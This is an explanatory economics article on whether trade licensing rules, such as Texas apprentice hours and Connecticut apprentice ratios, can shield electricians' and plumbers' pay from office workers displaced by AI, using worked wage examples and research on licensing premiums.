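# Can occupational licensing protect the skilled trades from workers displaced by AI?

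## What a trade licence is and who needs one

An occupational licence is legal permission to do a defined kind of work for pay. Governments license doctors and lawyers almost everywhere, and in many places they also license electricians and plumbers. If AI reduces the demand for some kinds of office work, some of the people who did that work, or had planned to, will look for jobs elsewhere. The skilled trades are an obvious choice because they don't require a degree and involve physical work that software can't do, such as fitting a boiler. More applicants for the same jobs would normally push pay down. Licensing might prevent that by keeping newcomers out, or it might only delay them. If it kept them out, tradespeople already at work, whom economists call incumbents, would gain, and the displaced office workers would lose. Blix (2025), who chairs Almega FutureTech, part of a Swedish employers'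 organisation, wants the EU to abolish at least all its non-medical regulated professions, except those that a majority of member states support, partly so that the economy can absorb workers displaced by AI. His proposal assumes that licences keep people out. Whether they do so in the trades depends a good deal on what the law requires and who has to meet those requirements.

The office workers in question are those with high AI exposure, meaning that AI can do or greatly speed up a large share of the tasks in their occupation. Office work scores high because it mostly uses and produces text, numbers or code, which AI systems can read and write directly. Manual trades score low because the work has to be done by hand, on the pipes and cables of a particular building. Exposure measures what AI can do rather than how many jobs have been lost, although employment has recently fallen in some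 exposed occupations.

### Licence, certification and registration

*Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (Kleiner and Krueger, 2009) sorts the regulation of occupations into three grades. Under registration, the lightest, people file their name, address and qualifications with a government agency before they start work, and may also have to pay a fee or post a bond. Under certification, anyone may do the work, but a public or private body examines those who want a credential and certifies those who pass, as with car mechanics. Licensing, the strictest, makes it illegal to work for pay without meeting the government's standard. Job titles are a poor guide to the grade. In the United States, for example, certified public accountants are licensed, because the law reserves certain work for them.

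The work reserved for licence holders is the licence's scope of practice, and a licence protects its holder only within that scope. Anyone in the United States may keep a company's books, but an accountant needs a licence for a narrower set of tasks, such as the compulsory audit of a listed company. An electrician's scope can be much wider, and in Texas it covers nearly everything an electrician does. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation (TDLR), which issues the licences, defines electrical work in *Apply for a New Journeyman Electrician License* as any labour or material used in installing, maintaining or extending a wiring system in, on or outside a building.

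### How many workers hold a licence

About one American worker in five holds an occupational licence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages* puts the share at 21.6 per cent, and *Analyzing the Effects of Occupational Licensing on Earnings Inequality* (Bae, Kleiner and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 21.7 per cent for 2022. In the early 1950s, state licensing laws covered less than 5 per cent of the workforce, according to Kleiner and Krueger.

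The share in the European Union is much the same. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the implementation of Directive 2005/36/EC* (2026) puts it at about 22 per cent of employed people, and counts more than 5,700 regulated professions across the member states. The percentage, however, comes from a 2016 Commission document. It matches the result of a telephone survey of 26,640 people in spring 2015, which Koumenta and Pagliero (2019) analysed in *Occupational Regulation in the European Union*.

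Older American writing often gives a much higher figure, 29 per cent. It comes from 2,513 telephone interviews that the research firm Westat carried out in the summer of 2008, with questions that Kleiner and Krueger used to identify licensed workers. In these interviews, 35 per cent of people said they had a licence or certification that a government agency required for their job. The 29 per cent figure excludes the people, about 6 per cent, who then said that someone without the credential could legally do the same job.

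The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal government's statistical agency for work and pay, has asked about licences in its monthly household survey since 2015. Interviewers ask whether a person holds an active certification or licence, and then whether any level of government issued it. If so, the Bureau counts it as a licence. In its *Frequently asked questions about data on certifications and licenses*, the Bureau warns against comparing the results with those of other surveys, because the wording, interview methods and population differ.

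These definitions do not explain why the Bureau's total is seven percentage points lower than Kleiner and Krueger's. They should make it higher, because the Bureau counts a licence even when the holder's present job does not require one, which was true of 13 per cent of employed licence holders in 2018. It also counts government-issued titles that nobody needs in order to do the work.

Error in the smaller survey is a more likely explanation. The response rate was 17.9 per cent, although Kleiner and Krueger saw no reason to think that this had skewed the result. More worryingly, in their own check on the answers, Westat tried to trace the credentials that 221 people had claimed, found information on 71 of the people, and believed that 20 of those had answered wrongly. If the same proportion of all claimed licences were mistaken, the 29 per cent figure would fall to about 21. This estimate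 is rough because the sample is tiny, and Westat may have looked for some of the missing licences at the wrong level of government. But Kleiner and Vorotnikov, writing later for the Institute for Justice, a law firm that fights licensing rules in court, found similar figures of 22 per cent in one national survey and 19 per cent when they combined it with a second.

The share of workers who hold a licence also varies widely by occupation. In 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 71.3 per cent of healthcare practitioners and technicians and 59.8 per cent of people in legal occupations had one, compared with 16.3 per cent in construction and extraction. The shares were lower still in office and administrative support (8.9 per cent) and in computing and mathematical jobs (6.4 per cent). A clerk or programmer who moved into a licensed trade would therefore probably be facing a licensing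 requirement for the first time.

The number of occupations a state licenses is also not a good guide to how many of its workers hold a licence. The R Street Institute's *How Occupational Licensing Requirements Affect Access to Middle-Skills Pathways* puts California among the states that license at least 75 occupations and Wyoming among those that license fewer than half as many. Yet Kleiner and Vorotnikov estimate that 17.2 per cent of workers in California hold a licence, compared with 22.8 per cent in Wyoming.

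### Becoming an electrician in Texas

Texas licenses individual workers. Anyone who does electrical work in the state, including beginners, needs some kind of licence unless the work is exempt.

A beginner takes out an apprentice licence before doing any electrical work. The licence costs $20 a year, according to *Licensing Guides* by ServiceTitan, a company that sells software to trade contractors. The apprentice then collects hours working under the supervision of a licensed electrician. Only hours of on-the-job training under a master electrician, the most senior grade, count towards the next licence. Classes may help an apprentice pass the examination, but the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation (TDLR) states its experience requirement entirely in hours on the job.

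After 7,000 of those hours, the apprentice may sit the journeyman examination, which the testing company PSI runs. A journeyman is a tradesperson who has finished training and may work without close supervision. TDLR's *Journeyman Electrician License Application* requires 8,000 hours before the state will issue the licence, even if the apprentice has already passed the examination. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year can therefore take the examination after three and a half years and get the licence after four. The application fee is $30, according to ServiceTitan.

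The master's licence takes longer. TDLR's *Apply for a New Master Electrician License* requires at least two years as a licensed journeyman and 12,000 hours under a master electrician, and each supervising master must verify the applicant's time. At the same pace, the hours take six years from the first day of work.

Fees are a trivial part of what it takes to get a licence. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, reports that the average American licence requires almost $300 in fees, 362 days of education and one exam. Becoming a journeyman in Texas costs less in fees but takes about four times as long, though an apprentice, unlike a student, earns a wage for most of that time.

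The law sets the number of hours, the rank of the supervisor and the examination, but it does not oblige anyone to provide the hours. A newcomer has to find a contractor willing to take on an apprentice, or win a place on a training programme run by employers or a union, and then stay in work under a master for four years. If contractors across the state took on 5,000 apprentices in a given year, at most 5,000 new journeymen could emerge from that intake four years later, whether 6,000 people had applied or 60,000. TDLR does not set the number of apprentices. That number depends on how much work contractors have and how many beginners they think they can use, and in a slump it may fall just when applications rise.

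### North Carolina licenses the contractor

North Carolina's rules apply to the business. Under North Carolina General Statutes' *Issuance of license* (2016), a person or firm may hold an electrical contractor's licence if it regularly employs, at each separate place of business, at least one "qualified individual" who has the duty and authority to supervise and direct the electrical work. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Article 4* defines a qualified individual as someone who has passed the state's qualifying examination for a particular class of licence. The three general classes are limited, intermediate and unlimited. According to Booth's *How to Get an Electrical Contractor License in North Carolina (2026)*, they differ in the experience they require and the projects they allow, and seven restricted classes cover specific types of electrical work.

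Anyone who wants to own an electrical business in North Carolina, or take responsibility for its work, has to pass the licensing examination or employ someone who has. The contractor's licence covers the electricians who work under that person, so they don't need their own, but they do need a job with a licensed firm.

A payroll clerk who loses her job and decides to become an electrician can start work in Dallas as soon as a contractor hires her and she has her apprentice licence. She then stays an apprentice for about four years, and no employer may send her out as a journeyman sooner, however quickly she learns. In Charlotte she can start as soon as a contractor hires her. Her employer can then give her any task that the qualified individual is prepared to supervise, and can pay her as a fully trained electrician once her work justifies it.

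Worker licensing limits how many people may do skilled work at a given time. Firm licensing limits how many businesses may sell that work to the public, but lets each business hire whom it likes. A journeyman in Texas therefore has some legal protection against a sudden influx of competitors, while an employed electrician in North Carolina has much less. North Carolina's licensing mainly protects the contractor, who as an employer benefits from having many applicants.

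National statistics blur this distinction. Kleiner and Vorotnikov estimate that the same share of workers, 18.9 per cent, hold a licence in Texas and in North Carolina. Research on pay has a related problem, which Bae and colleagues describe as the difference between coverage and attainment. Studies of coverage count everyone in an occupation with a licensing law as licensed, while studies of attainment count only people who hold a licence themselves. The clerk in Charlotte would be licensed in the first kind of study and unlicensed in the second. The federal household survey measures attainment, and its interviewers tell people to leave out licences that belong to a business. This probably helps explain why only 41 per cent of American electricians in the 2018 survey held a licence.

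### Trades that anyone may enter

Carpenters and house painters seldom need a licence, though some states require the building contractor to hold one, as North Carolina does for electrical work. In the same 2018 survey, about 42 per cent of full-time electricians held a licence or certification, compared with about 36 per cent of plumbers and pipefitters and 8 per cent of carpenters.

Carpentry still takes years to learn, and a contractor will not pay a beginner a skilled carpenter's wage. But the barrier is skill, so someone who has learned only part of the trade, such as hanging doors or laying floors, can sell that work straight away without passing an exam. An electrician's apprentice in Texas cannot work independently, even on the parts of the trade they have already learned.

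About five in six American construction workers hold no licence, although people who describe the trades as a refuge from AI tend to be thinking of electricians or plumbers. Some of these unlicensed workers work in licensed trades under another person's authority. Many others, like most carpenters, work in trades that a displaced office worker could enter with only an employer's permission.

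## The case that licences protect the trades

Licences may protect the trades because a newcomer needs the state's permission to work as well as a job offer from an employer. If the state issues no more licences when more people apply, the additional applicants can't compete for the trade's work or lower its pay.

### The theory of entry control

The theory comes largely from two University of Chicago economists, Milton Friedman and George Stigler, who both meant it as a criticism of licensing. In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman (1962) argued that licensing almost inevitably gives control over entry to the people already in the occupation. They usually ask for the law, and they then fill the boards that decide who qualifies. Customers rarely resist, because each spends little on a service such as plumbing. People who fail to get a licence have the most reason to object, but they have to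 find other work and soon lose interest.

Friedman thought an examination at the end of training was a fairly weak barrier, because someone who has spent years preparing will keep retaking it. He thought limiting the number of training places worked much better, because it stops people from becoming candidates at all. His main example was American medicine. Nearly every state licensed only graduates of medical schools that the American Medical Association had approved. During the 1930s Depression, the association's education council told the schools that they were admitting more students than they could train properly, and within a year or two every school had cut its intake.

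After 1933, many doctors fled Germany and Austria and wanted to practise in the United States. Friedman wrote that the country nevertheless admitted the same number of foreign-trained doctors to practice in the next five years as in the previous five, and he attributed this to much stricter requirements for foreigners. He gave no source for the figure. If it is right, licensing held back people who were fully trained, which is harder than holding back beginners.

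Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, explained that an occupation would rather control entry than receive a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it, while control over entry keeps the gain for existing members. A licence is an effective barrier, he wrote, because working without one is a criminal offence. He gave the example of road haulage between American states, which required a federal certificate. The number of certified carriers had steadily fallen, even though freight volume had grown immensely and the government was receiving more than 5,000 applications a year.

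Stigler's evidence on occupations was weaker. He tried to use an occupation's size and its concentration in large cities to predict when each state first licensed it, and he conceded that the results were not robust. But he was testing which occupations obtain licences, not how licences affect pay.

### Who says the trades are safe from AI

Most prominent people who now recommend the trades point to a shortage of workers. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told graduates in May 2026 that this was the time for electricians and plumbers, and Fortune (2026) linked his optimism to data centre construction. Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, said the United States would run out of the electricians it needs for data centres. According to Fortune (2025), he blamed deportations and a lack of interest among young Americans. Lake (2026), in *‘Plumbers regularly earn more than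 lawyers’*, reports similar views from Jim Farley, head of Ford, and the entrepreneur Daniel Priestley, who thinks student loans drew too many people into degrees.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, recommends plumbing for a different reason. He expects AI to take a long time to match people at physical manipulation, NDTV reported in 2025. Plumbers also come near the bottom of several rankings of AI exposure, according to *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026).

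Neither a labour shortage nor the clumsiness of robots gives much reason to think the trades are safe from an influx of office workers. A shortage raises pay until enough people join the trade, so an influx would end it. Robots' clumsiness makes plumbers hard to replace with machines, but a former paralegal who has learned plumbing could still compete with them for work.

No prominent person seems to have argued publicly that licences will protect tradespeople's pay from displaced office workers. Gene Marks, an accountant and columnist, comes closest. In *Want job security in the age of AI?* (2025), he advises readers to get a state licence of almost any kind, and mentions electrical work and plumbing among the options. But he is thinking about competition from machines, and expects licensed people to operate the new tools while AI replaces many of the unlicensed staff in software, marketing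 and customer service.

Critics of licensing come closer to describing that effect, though they consider it a fault. The R Street Institute warns that licences may make it harder for workers displaced by AI to move into growing occupations. The Archbridge Institute and researchers at Brookings want looser licensing rules for the same reason. If these critics are right about how much licences obstruct newcomers, existing tradespeople face less competition.

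Some evidence suggests that a licence helps its holder when jobs are scarce. Blair and a co-author (2024) studied the Great Recession and the Covid-19 recession, and found that unemployment rose by 0.8 to 1 percentage point less among licensed workers than among comparable unlicensed ones, an increase about 27 per cent smaller. But a recession mainly reduces the demand for workers, whereas displaced workers moving into the trades would increase the supply. The result also covers licensed workers in general, not electricians or plumbers in particular.

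### The example of 1,000 electricians

Imagine a region with 1,000 electricians who each earn $30 an hour. Suppose that the elasticity of labour demand is −1, so that employers cut hiring by one per cent when pay rises by one per cent. Customers then spend the same total on electricians' labour whatever the wage, which here is $30,000 for each hour that the whole workforce is on the job. If N electricians are at work, the hourly wage is:

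30 × 1,000 / N

Now suppose 200 office workers lose their jobs and turn to electrical work. If they can start at once and are as able as the incumbents, N rises to 1,200 and the wage falls to $25. An incumbent who works 2,000 hours a year loses $10,000. If the licence keeps the number of electricians at 1,000, the wage stays at $30 and the 200 newcomers have to look for other work.

The example assumes that everyone works the same hours, no incumbent leaves, customers' demand doesn't change, and the wage adjusts until everyone allowed to do the work has a job. It also treats the newcomers as fully trained electricians, which is unrealistic but isolates the effect of the licence. The closest real case is probably Norwegian construction, where immigrants entered unlicensed trades much more easily than licensed ones.

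The benefit to incumbents depends heavily on the elasticity. At −0.5, the same 200 newcomers would push the wage down to $20.83, while at −2 it would fall only to $27.39. Closing a trade therefore benefits its members most when customers can't easily cut back, as when a pipe bursts. Rottenberg (1962), in *The Economics of Occupational Licensing*, expected restrictive licensing to be more common in such trades for this reason.

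### What would keep the wage at $30

To protect a trade, a licence has to limit the number of places, not merely make entry expensive. Rottenberg explained that when a licence costs time and money, people keep entering until the trade's higher pay only just makes up for the cost, whereas a fixed limit keeps some people out however much they would pay, provided that it is lower than the number who would otherwise enter. The difference matters if AI reduces office pay. Someone who can earn $28 an hour in an office would not accept any training cost to become an electrician at $25. If the most she could earn elsewhere fell to $18, she would accept a cost worth up to $7 an hour. An expensive licence would therefore deter fewer people just when more of them were looking for work, while a fixed limit would admit no more than before.

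The authorities also have to enforce the licence. If the 200 newcomers do electrical work for cash without one, they still add to the supply. Stigler, for example, thought it would be very hard to restrict the supply of domestic servants. In the trades, enforcement may vary with the type of job. Rottenberg suggested that a plumbers' union might enforce the law on building sites but not in maintenance.

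Licensing also protects electricians only if customers have few substitutes for them. Friedman argued that if certified workers become too expensive, customers turn to uncertified ones. Licensing prevents this only for work that requires a licence. Connecticut, for example, lets homeowners wire their own single-family houses and lets industrial firms use their own staff to maintain the wiring on their premises.

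Finally, demand must not fall, because licensing can limit the number of competitors but can't keep customers spending. If some customers lose their office jobs and total spending on electricians falls by 10 per cent, the wage drops to $27 even if no newcomers get in.

### Training places as a cap

Few legislatures would openly cap a state's electricians at 1,000. Rottenberg noted that they prefer to raise entry requirements, which they can defend as protecting the public. But some requirements still limit numbers. Texas, for example, requires supervised hours, which a newcomer can't buy if contractors have no openings.

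Supervision ratios can tighten this limit by restricting the number of apprentices for each qualified worker. Connecticut has a strict ratio for electrical and plumbing firms. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Chapter 393* (2026), a firm with up to three licensed workers may have one apprentice for each of them. It needs six licensed workers for a fourth apprentice and three more for each one after that, so ten apprentices require 24 licensed workers. The news site Inside Investigator points out that the rule covers hiring as well as supervision on the job, unlike the rules in surrounding states.

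Suppose the 1,000 electricians work in 40 firms of 25. Connecticut's rule would allow each firm ten apprentices, or 400 in all. If training takes four years and nobody drops out, about 100 places open each year. The 200 office workers would compete for them with school-leavers and other applicants, and at least half of the office workers would not get in that year.

This slows an influx considerably, but the number of electricians can still grow beyond 1,000. If a career lasts 40 years, about 25 electricians retire each year while up to 100 apprentices qualify. To keep the total steady, the firms would have to train only about 100 apprentices at a time, rather than the 400 the law allows. If the electricians all worked in firms with no more than three licensed workers, the ratio would allow 1,000 apprentices.

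Even so, the ratio holds some firms back. Before Connecticut changed its procedure in 2025, a contractors' association said that roughly 20 per cent of its apprentices were not working, according to the Hartford Business Journal. The association was campaigning for a looser ratio that would let firms employ them, so its figure may not be typical of the state.

Connecticut also grants exceptions quite freely. Since October 2025, the Connecticut Department of Consumer Protection's *Ratio Relief* programme has let firms apply for up to one apprentice per licensed worker. By mid-April 2026 the department had received 55 applications and granted 89 per cent of them, Inside Investigator found. All five refusals were of requests for more than eight additional apprentices. The department refused one electrical firm's request for 14, then approved eight.

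Minnesota's default apprentice ratio for the building trades is close to Connecticut's, with one apprentice for the first qualified worker on a site and another for every three after that, according to the Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *Apprenticeship ratios*. But in other places the ratio would hardly limit an influx. Colorado, for example, lets a licensed electrician supervise three apprentices at a job site, according to a comparison of state laws in the records of the Maine Legislature. At that rate 1,000 electricians could supervise 3,000 apprentices, so the limit would be how many apprentices contractors wanted to hire.

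Unions tend to defend strict ratios of apprentices to qualified workers. The Daily Reporter (2026) reported that plumbers' and electricians' unions opposed a bill to change the ratio in Wisconsin, while the bill's supporters said that large construction projects would need more workers. In Manitoba, the electricians' union IBEW campaigned to restore a limit of one apprentice per qualified worker. The province had introduced that limit in 2000, a year after an unsupervised apprentice was electrocuted. The safety argument is serious, and a rule that prevents accidents can also restrict entry.

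The pressure to loosen ratios has mostly come from a shortage of workers. New York proposed more flexible ratios in August 2026, and Labor & Union Affairs attributes the proposal to major building projects and retirements. An influx of office workers would add applicants but not work, so contractors could no longer argue that they were short of people. They might still want more apprentices, who cost less than journeymen and could partly replace them.

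## The case that licences only delay entry

Most trade licences have no fixed quota. In a state that issues a journeyman's licence to everyone who completes the hours and passes the examination, anyone who finds a contractor to train under can earn one. Licensing would then delay displaced office workers for a few years, after which they would compete with existing tradespeople on equal terms.

Office workers who grew up in the country where they work are also well placed to meet the licensing requirements. The refugee doctors of the 1930s faced requirements that American states had tightened for foreigners. A payroll clerk from Dallas already speaks the language of the examination and has the right to work. Her main cost is the pay she gives up while she trains. BlackRock is spending $100 million to train plumbers, electricians and heating technicians, and the retailer Lowe's is spending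 $250 million, according to Fortune (2026). Licensing doesn't usually seem to shrink an occupation either, since the sociologist Beth Redbird found that licensed occupations tend to grow.

### Forty more apprentices a year

Consider again the region with 1,000 electricians who each earn $30 an hour. American plumbers earn about the same: *Plumbing or college* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives a median of $63,800 a year, or about $31 an hour for a 40-hour week. Earlier, all 200 office workers arrived as fully trained electricians. Suppose instead that 40 of them start apprenticeships each year for five years, on top of the usual intake that replaces retiring electricians. Each trains for four years, doing half as much work as a qualified electrician. Even Connecticut's strict ratio would allow this, since it leaves this workforce about 75 places a year beyond those needed to replace retirements.

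| Year | Newcomers in training | Newcomers qualified | Effective number of electricians | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 1,020 | $29.41 |
| 2 | 80 | 0 | 1,040 | $28.85 |
| 3 | 120 | 0 | 1,060 | $28.30 |
| 4 | 160 | 0 | 1,080 | $27.78 |
| 5 | 160 | 40 | 1,120 | $26.79 |
| 6 | 120 | 80 | 1,140 | $26.32 |
| 7 | 80 | 120 | 1,160 | $25.86 |
| 8 | 40 | 160 | 1,180 | $25.42 |
| 9 | 0 | 200 | 1,200 | $25.00 |

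Pay starts to fall in the first year, four years before any newcomer qualifies, because apprentices start doing paid work immediately. By year 9 the wage is $25, the level it would have reached at once if the 200 could have started as trained electricians. An unsigned essay, *Why Trades are Not Safe from AI and Robotics*, also argues, without numbers, that displaced workers can put pressure on a trade through its apprenticeships and helper jobs, long before they reach the top of it.

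The delay still saves incumbents a good deal of money. An electrician who works 2,000 hours a year loses about $42,600 over the first eight years, compared with $80,000 if all 200 newcomers had arrived fully trained in year 1. Someone who retires within those eight years never takes the full pay cut. A 25-year-old electrician benefits from the same delay but then works for three decades at $25 an hour.

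The licence accounts for only the part of this delay that exceeds the time needed to learn the trade. Carpenters also take years to learn their trade, mostly without needing a licence, and a former clerk would have to learn wiring whatever the law required.

The early fall in pay also depends on how useful apprentices are. If supervising them took electricians as much time as the apprentices' work saved, the wage would stay at $30 for four years. It would then drop to $28.85 in year 5, when the first 40 apprentices qualified, and still reach $25 in year 9.

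### What an uncapped licence is worth

There is no reason for entry to stop at 200. By Rottenberg's reasoning, the cost of entering the trade determines how much more it can pay than other jobs in the long run.

Suppose that training costs a newcomer $60,000 in forgone pay, which she expects to recover over 25 years of work after she qualifies. She also wants a return of 5 per cent a year, because she could have invested the money or has had to borrow it. The extra pay she needs each year is:

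60,000 × 0.05 / (1 − 1.05⁻²⁵) = $4,257

At 2,000 hours a year, that is about $2.13 an hour. Suppose the most she could earn in another job, her outside wage, is $28 an hour. She will then train as an electrician only if she expects to earn at least $30.13. More people like her apply when electricians earn more than that, and fewer apply when they earn less, in which case retirements gradually reduce the workforce until pay recovers.

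Now suppose that AI lowers the outside wage to $20. She still needs a premium of $2.13, so people keep entering the trade until electricians earn $22.13. Electricians have then lost $8 an hour, the same as the office workers. An uncapped licence preserves the gap between electricians' pay and other people's, so when other people's pay falls, electricians' pay eventually falls too. In the region with 1,000 electricians, the wage would reach $22.13 when their number had grown to about 1,356.

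If workers could enter the licensed trades freely, any remaining wage gap between those trades and other work would close. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) presents a theoretical model of automation that assumes workers move freely between a market sector and a public one, so both pay the same wage.

Holding the cost of training at $60,000 probably overstates the premium. Spread over four years of full-time work, that cost is $7.50 an hour, so a clerk who could earn $28 elsewhere must be earning $20.50 as an apprentice. If her outside wage fell to $20 and apprentices still earned $20.50, she would give up nothing by training, and the premium would disappear. Apprentices' pay would probably fall too, because so many people would be applying. If it fell in proportion to the outside wage, training would cost her about $43,000 and the premium would be $1.52. A subsidy that covered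 half of the original $60,000 would also reduce the premium, to $1.06.

The outside wage is the least certain number in the calculation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reports that in past episodes, displaced workers consistently recovered less than their old income, although economies often absorbed them at higher wages eventually. A fall from $28 to $20 would mean recovering 71 per cent of the old wage. In *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*, Todd (2025) expects automation to raise average wages before it lowers them, because the tasks that AI can't do become bottlenecks. If enough of those tasks were open to former clerks, the outside wage might not fall at all, and few clerks would have a reason to retrain as electricians.

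Todd also expects skills to gain value if other people find them hard to learn. Electrical work takes a long time to learn, but if most people who start an apprenticeship can finish it, the training makes the trade slower to enter without making the skill scarce in the way a rare talent is.

### Estate agents and rising house prices

Economists can test this reasoning on estate agents in the United States. Every state licenses them, but the licence is cheap. Kenney (2025), in *Market Concentration, Labor Quality, and Efficiency*, puts the total fees at between $400 and $1,000. In Massachusetts, applicants must take 24 hours of classes and pass a written exam, according to Barwick and Pathak (2011), in *The Costs of Free Entry*.

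By the method above, an entry cost of $1,000 would support a premium of less than four cents an hour. Getting established costs more than the licence. A model in *Heterogeneous Real Estate Agents and the Housing Cycle* (Gilbukh and Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2023) implies an entry cost of about $20,000, but even that would support a premium of only about 70 cents an hour. If free entry works as Rottenberg thought, real estate agents should keep very little of any windfall.

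American real estate agents typically charged 6 per cent of the selling price, so they earned more from the same sale when land prices rose. *Can Free Entry Be Inefficient?* (Hsieh and Moretti, 2003) compared 282 metropolitan areas using the 1980 and 1990 censuses. Where land prices rose, agents became a larger share of the city's workers, each sold fewer houses per hour worked, and the real wage of a typical agent did not change.

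Hsieh's *The Tragedy of the Commission*, a set of slides on the research, shows how this happened by comparing Boston and Minneapolis. It puts the price of a house in 1980 at $100,000 in both cities, with the average agent selling six houses in Boston and seven in Minneapolis. By 1990 the price had doubled in Boston and stayed the same in Minneapolis, and the average agent sold 3.3 houses in Boston and 6.6 in Minneapolis. At a commission of six per cent, Boston's home sellers were paying twice as much per house as those in Minneapolis, but the average agent in each city earned the same $39,600.

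Autor (2016), in *Lecture Note 9 — Applied Competitive Analysis*, explains the result with a formula much like the one for the 1,000 electricians. An agent's expected pay is the total commission in the market divided by the number of agents. Each new agent takes a share of the total without adding to it, and people keep entering until expected pay falls to what the next person could earn elsewhere or thinks her free time is worth.

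Customers would fare better in the trades than they did in real estate. Because the commission rate was fixed, extra agents didn't make selling a house cheaper, and Hsieh estimated that $8.2 billion of the $16 billion that agents earned in 1990 was wasted. Extra electricians would lower the price of electrical work, so customers could buy more of it. Incumbent tradespeople would still lose about as much income as incumbent agents did.

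Hsieh and Moretti acknowledged that agents in expensive cities may have sold fewer houses because they gave each customer better service, but they found that buyers in those cities spent only slightly longer searching.

Later work has found that agents keep a little of the gain. In *Real Estate Agent Earnings and Local Housing Prices*, Hirsch, Macpherson and Qu (2022) used data for 1996 to 2021 and found that agents earned about 3 per cent more where houses cost 10 per cent more. Other workers in those places also earned about 2 per cent more, so only about 1 per cent was particular to agents. Barwick and Pathak estimated that agents in Greater Boston earned an average of $63,300 in commissions when prices rose by about half, and would have earned $59,700 if prices had not risen.

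Unlike these agents, who were pursuing a gain, displaced office workers would be trying to escape a loss. In theory, that shouldn't matter much, because a newcomer compares the trade's pay with what she could earn elsewhere, and a change in either can lead her to enter. There is also some anecdotal evidence that people entered because they had lost other work. For *An open house for real estate agents*, Mahon (2005) spoke to the president of the St Paul estate agents' association in Minnesota, whose membership had grown from 2,300 to more than 4,000 in two years. He said many of the new members were laid-off workers who had used public retraining money to get a licence. But the housing market was also booming, so the layoffs can explain only part of the growth.

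### Years of training instead of weeks

One objection is that an estate agent can qualify in weeks, while an electrician needs years. Longer requirements seem to slow entry. *Real estate agent dynamism and licensing entry barriers* (Ingram and Yelowitz, 2019) found that in 100 large metropolitan areas, a 10 per cent rise in house prices brought in 4 per cent more agents, and that stricter licensing reduced this response by 30 per cent. Yet agents need only classes and examinations, which take far less time than the 8,000 hours on the job that Texas requires of an electrician.

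Nursing is a closer parallel, because registered nurses need a licence and usually two to four years of education. Their numbers still rose when other work became scarce. Buerhaus, Staiger and Auerbach (2004), in *New Signs Of A Strengthening U.S. Nurse Labor Market?*, attributed two years of strong growth in nurses' employment to higher pay, high unemployment in the wider economy and recruitment campaigns. RAND's *More Young People Are Becoming Nurses* (2011) reports that the number of registered nurses aged 23 to 26 rose from 102,000 in 2002 to 165,000 in 2009, partly because the recession and the long decline in manufacturing jobs left young people with fewer alternatives.

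But nursing schools had also expanded, and some offered faster courses. Buerhaus, Auerbach and Staiger (2009) warned that shortages would return unless the schools could train still more nurses. Newcomers had entered despite the years of study, but a lack of places might have kept them out. For the trades, this means the number of apprenticeships matters more than their length.

In the calculation, longer or more expensive training raises the premium. If the cost doubled to $120,000, the premium would double to $4.26, and electricians would earn $24.26 instead of $22.13 at an outside wage of $20. But they would still lose the same $8 an hour when the outside wage fell from $28 to $20.

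The premium a newcomer needs also depends on how long she has left to work and the interest rate she pays. A 50-year-old with only 15 working years left after training needs $2.89 an hour to recover $60,000. Someone who has 25 years but must borrow the money at 15 per cent needs $4.64. Kiplinger's *We Can't Weld Our Way Out of an AI Employment Crisis* argues that millions of displaced professionals could not move into a trade without serious financial and psychological harm. Smith (2026), in *So You Think You Could Be An Electrician?*, describes breaking both heels in a construction accident at 20, and thinks many people would reasonably turn down a trade because of the physical danger.

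But a licence can be a weak barrier even if only some people find it worth getting. If enough people in their twenties will train for a premium of $2.13, they will bring the premium down to that level, even if every 50-year-old stays away. The licence would protect incumbents from many of the office workers who had lost their jobs, but not from younger people who would otherwise have taken office jobs.

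Long training also makes an influx harder to reverse. Barwick and Pathak report that membership of the National Association of Realtors, the main American estate agents' body, fell by 20 per cent between 2006 and 2009 as the housing market collapsed. Those agents had invested little in their licences. An electrician who could earn $20 elsewhere has reason to stay for any wage above that, because he can't recover four years of training by leaving. But nobody with that alternative would start an apprenticeship expecting to earn less than $22.13.

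Newcomers may also misjudge what the trade will pay by the time they qualify. In year 4 of the example, the wage is still $27.78, which is attractive to a clerk who could otherwise earn $20, but 160 extra apprentices are already in training. If too many people join them, pay could fall below $22.13 and stay there until enough electricians retire.

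## How much licences raise pay

If anyone who pays for the training can enter a licensed trade, its workers should earn more than people in similar jobs by roughly the cost of the training, which was $2.13 an hour for the electricians in the calculation. A trade that limits its numbers could keep a much larger gap. Economists call the extra pay of licensed workers over comparable unlicensed workers the licensing premium. Most American estimates of it lie between about 4 and 18 per cent, though one very large study found no premium.

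### Finding comparable workers

The raw difference in pay is much larger. Brookings' *How occupational licensing matters for wages and careers* puts median pay at $25.00 an hour for people with a licence and $18.80 for people without, a gap of 33 per cent. But the licensed group includes doctors and lawyers, who would probably earn more than most people under any law. Researchers try to remove such differences with a regression, which estimates how pay varies with one characteristic among people who are alike in the others:

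log of hourly wage = a + b × licence + c × other characteristics + error

Here "licence" is 1 for people who hold a licence and 0 for those who don't, and the other characteristics usually include age, schooling, sex, union membership and region. The premium is b, so a value of 0.075 means that licensed workers earn about 7.5 per cent more than similar people without a licence.

Studies can't adjust for every characteristic that affects pay. Someone who finishes a four-year apprenticeship may be more capable or persistent than someone who gives up, and so would probably have earned more even without a licence. Licensed jobs also tend to need more training, which employers would pay extra for even if the law didn't require it. Both problems make the licence premium look too large. Comparing people within the same occupation reduces these errors but doesn't remove them.

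Union membership can also distort estimates of how much licences raise pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in a 2014 article that about 32 per cent of electricians belonged to a union, while unions represented 13.8 per cent of all construction workers. If union membership raises pay by 18 per cent, a researcher who ignored it would find that electricians earned about 3 per cent more than the average construction worker, even if their licences had no effect.

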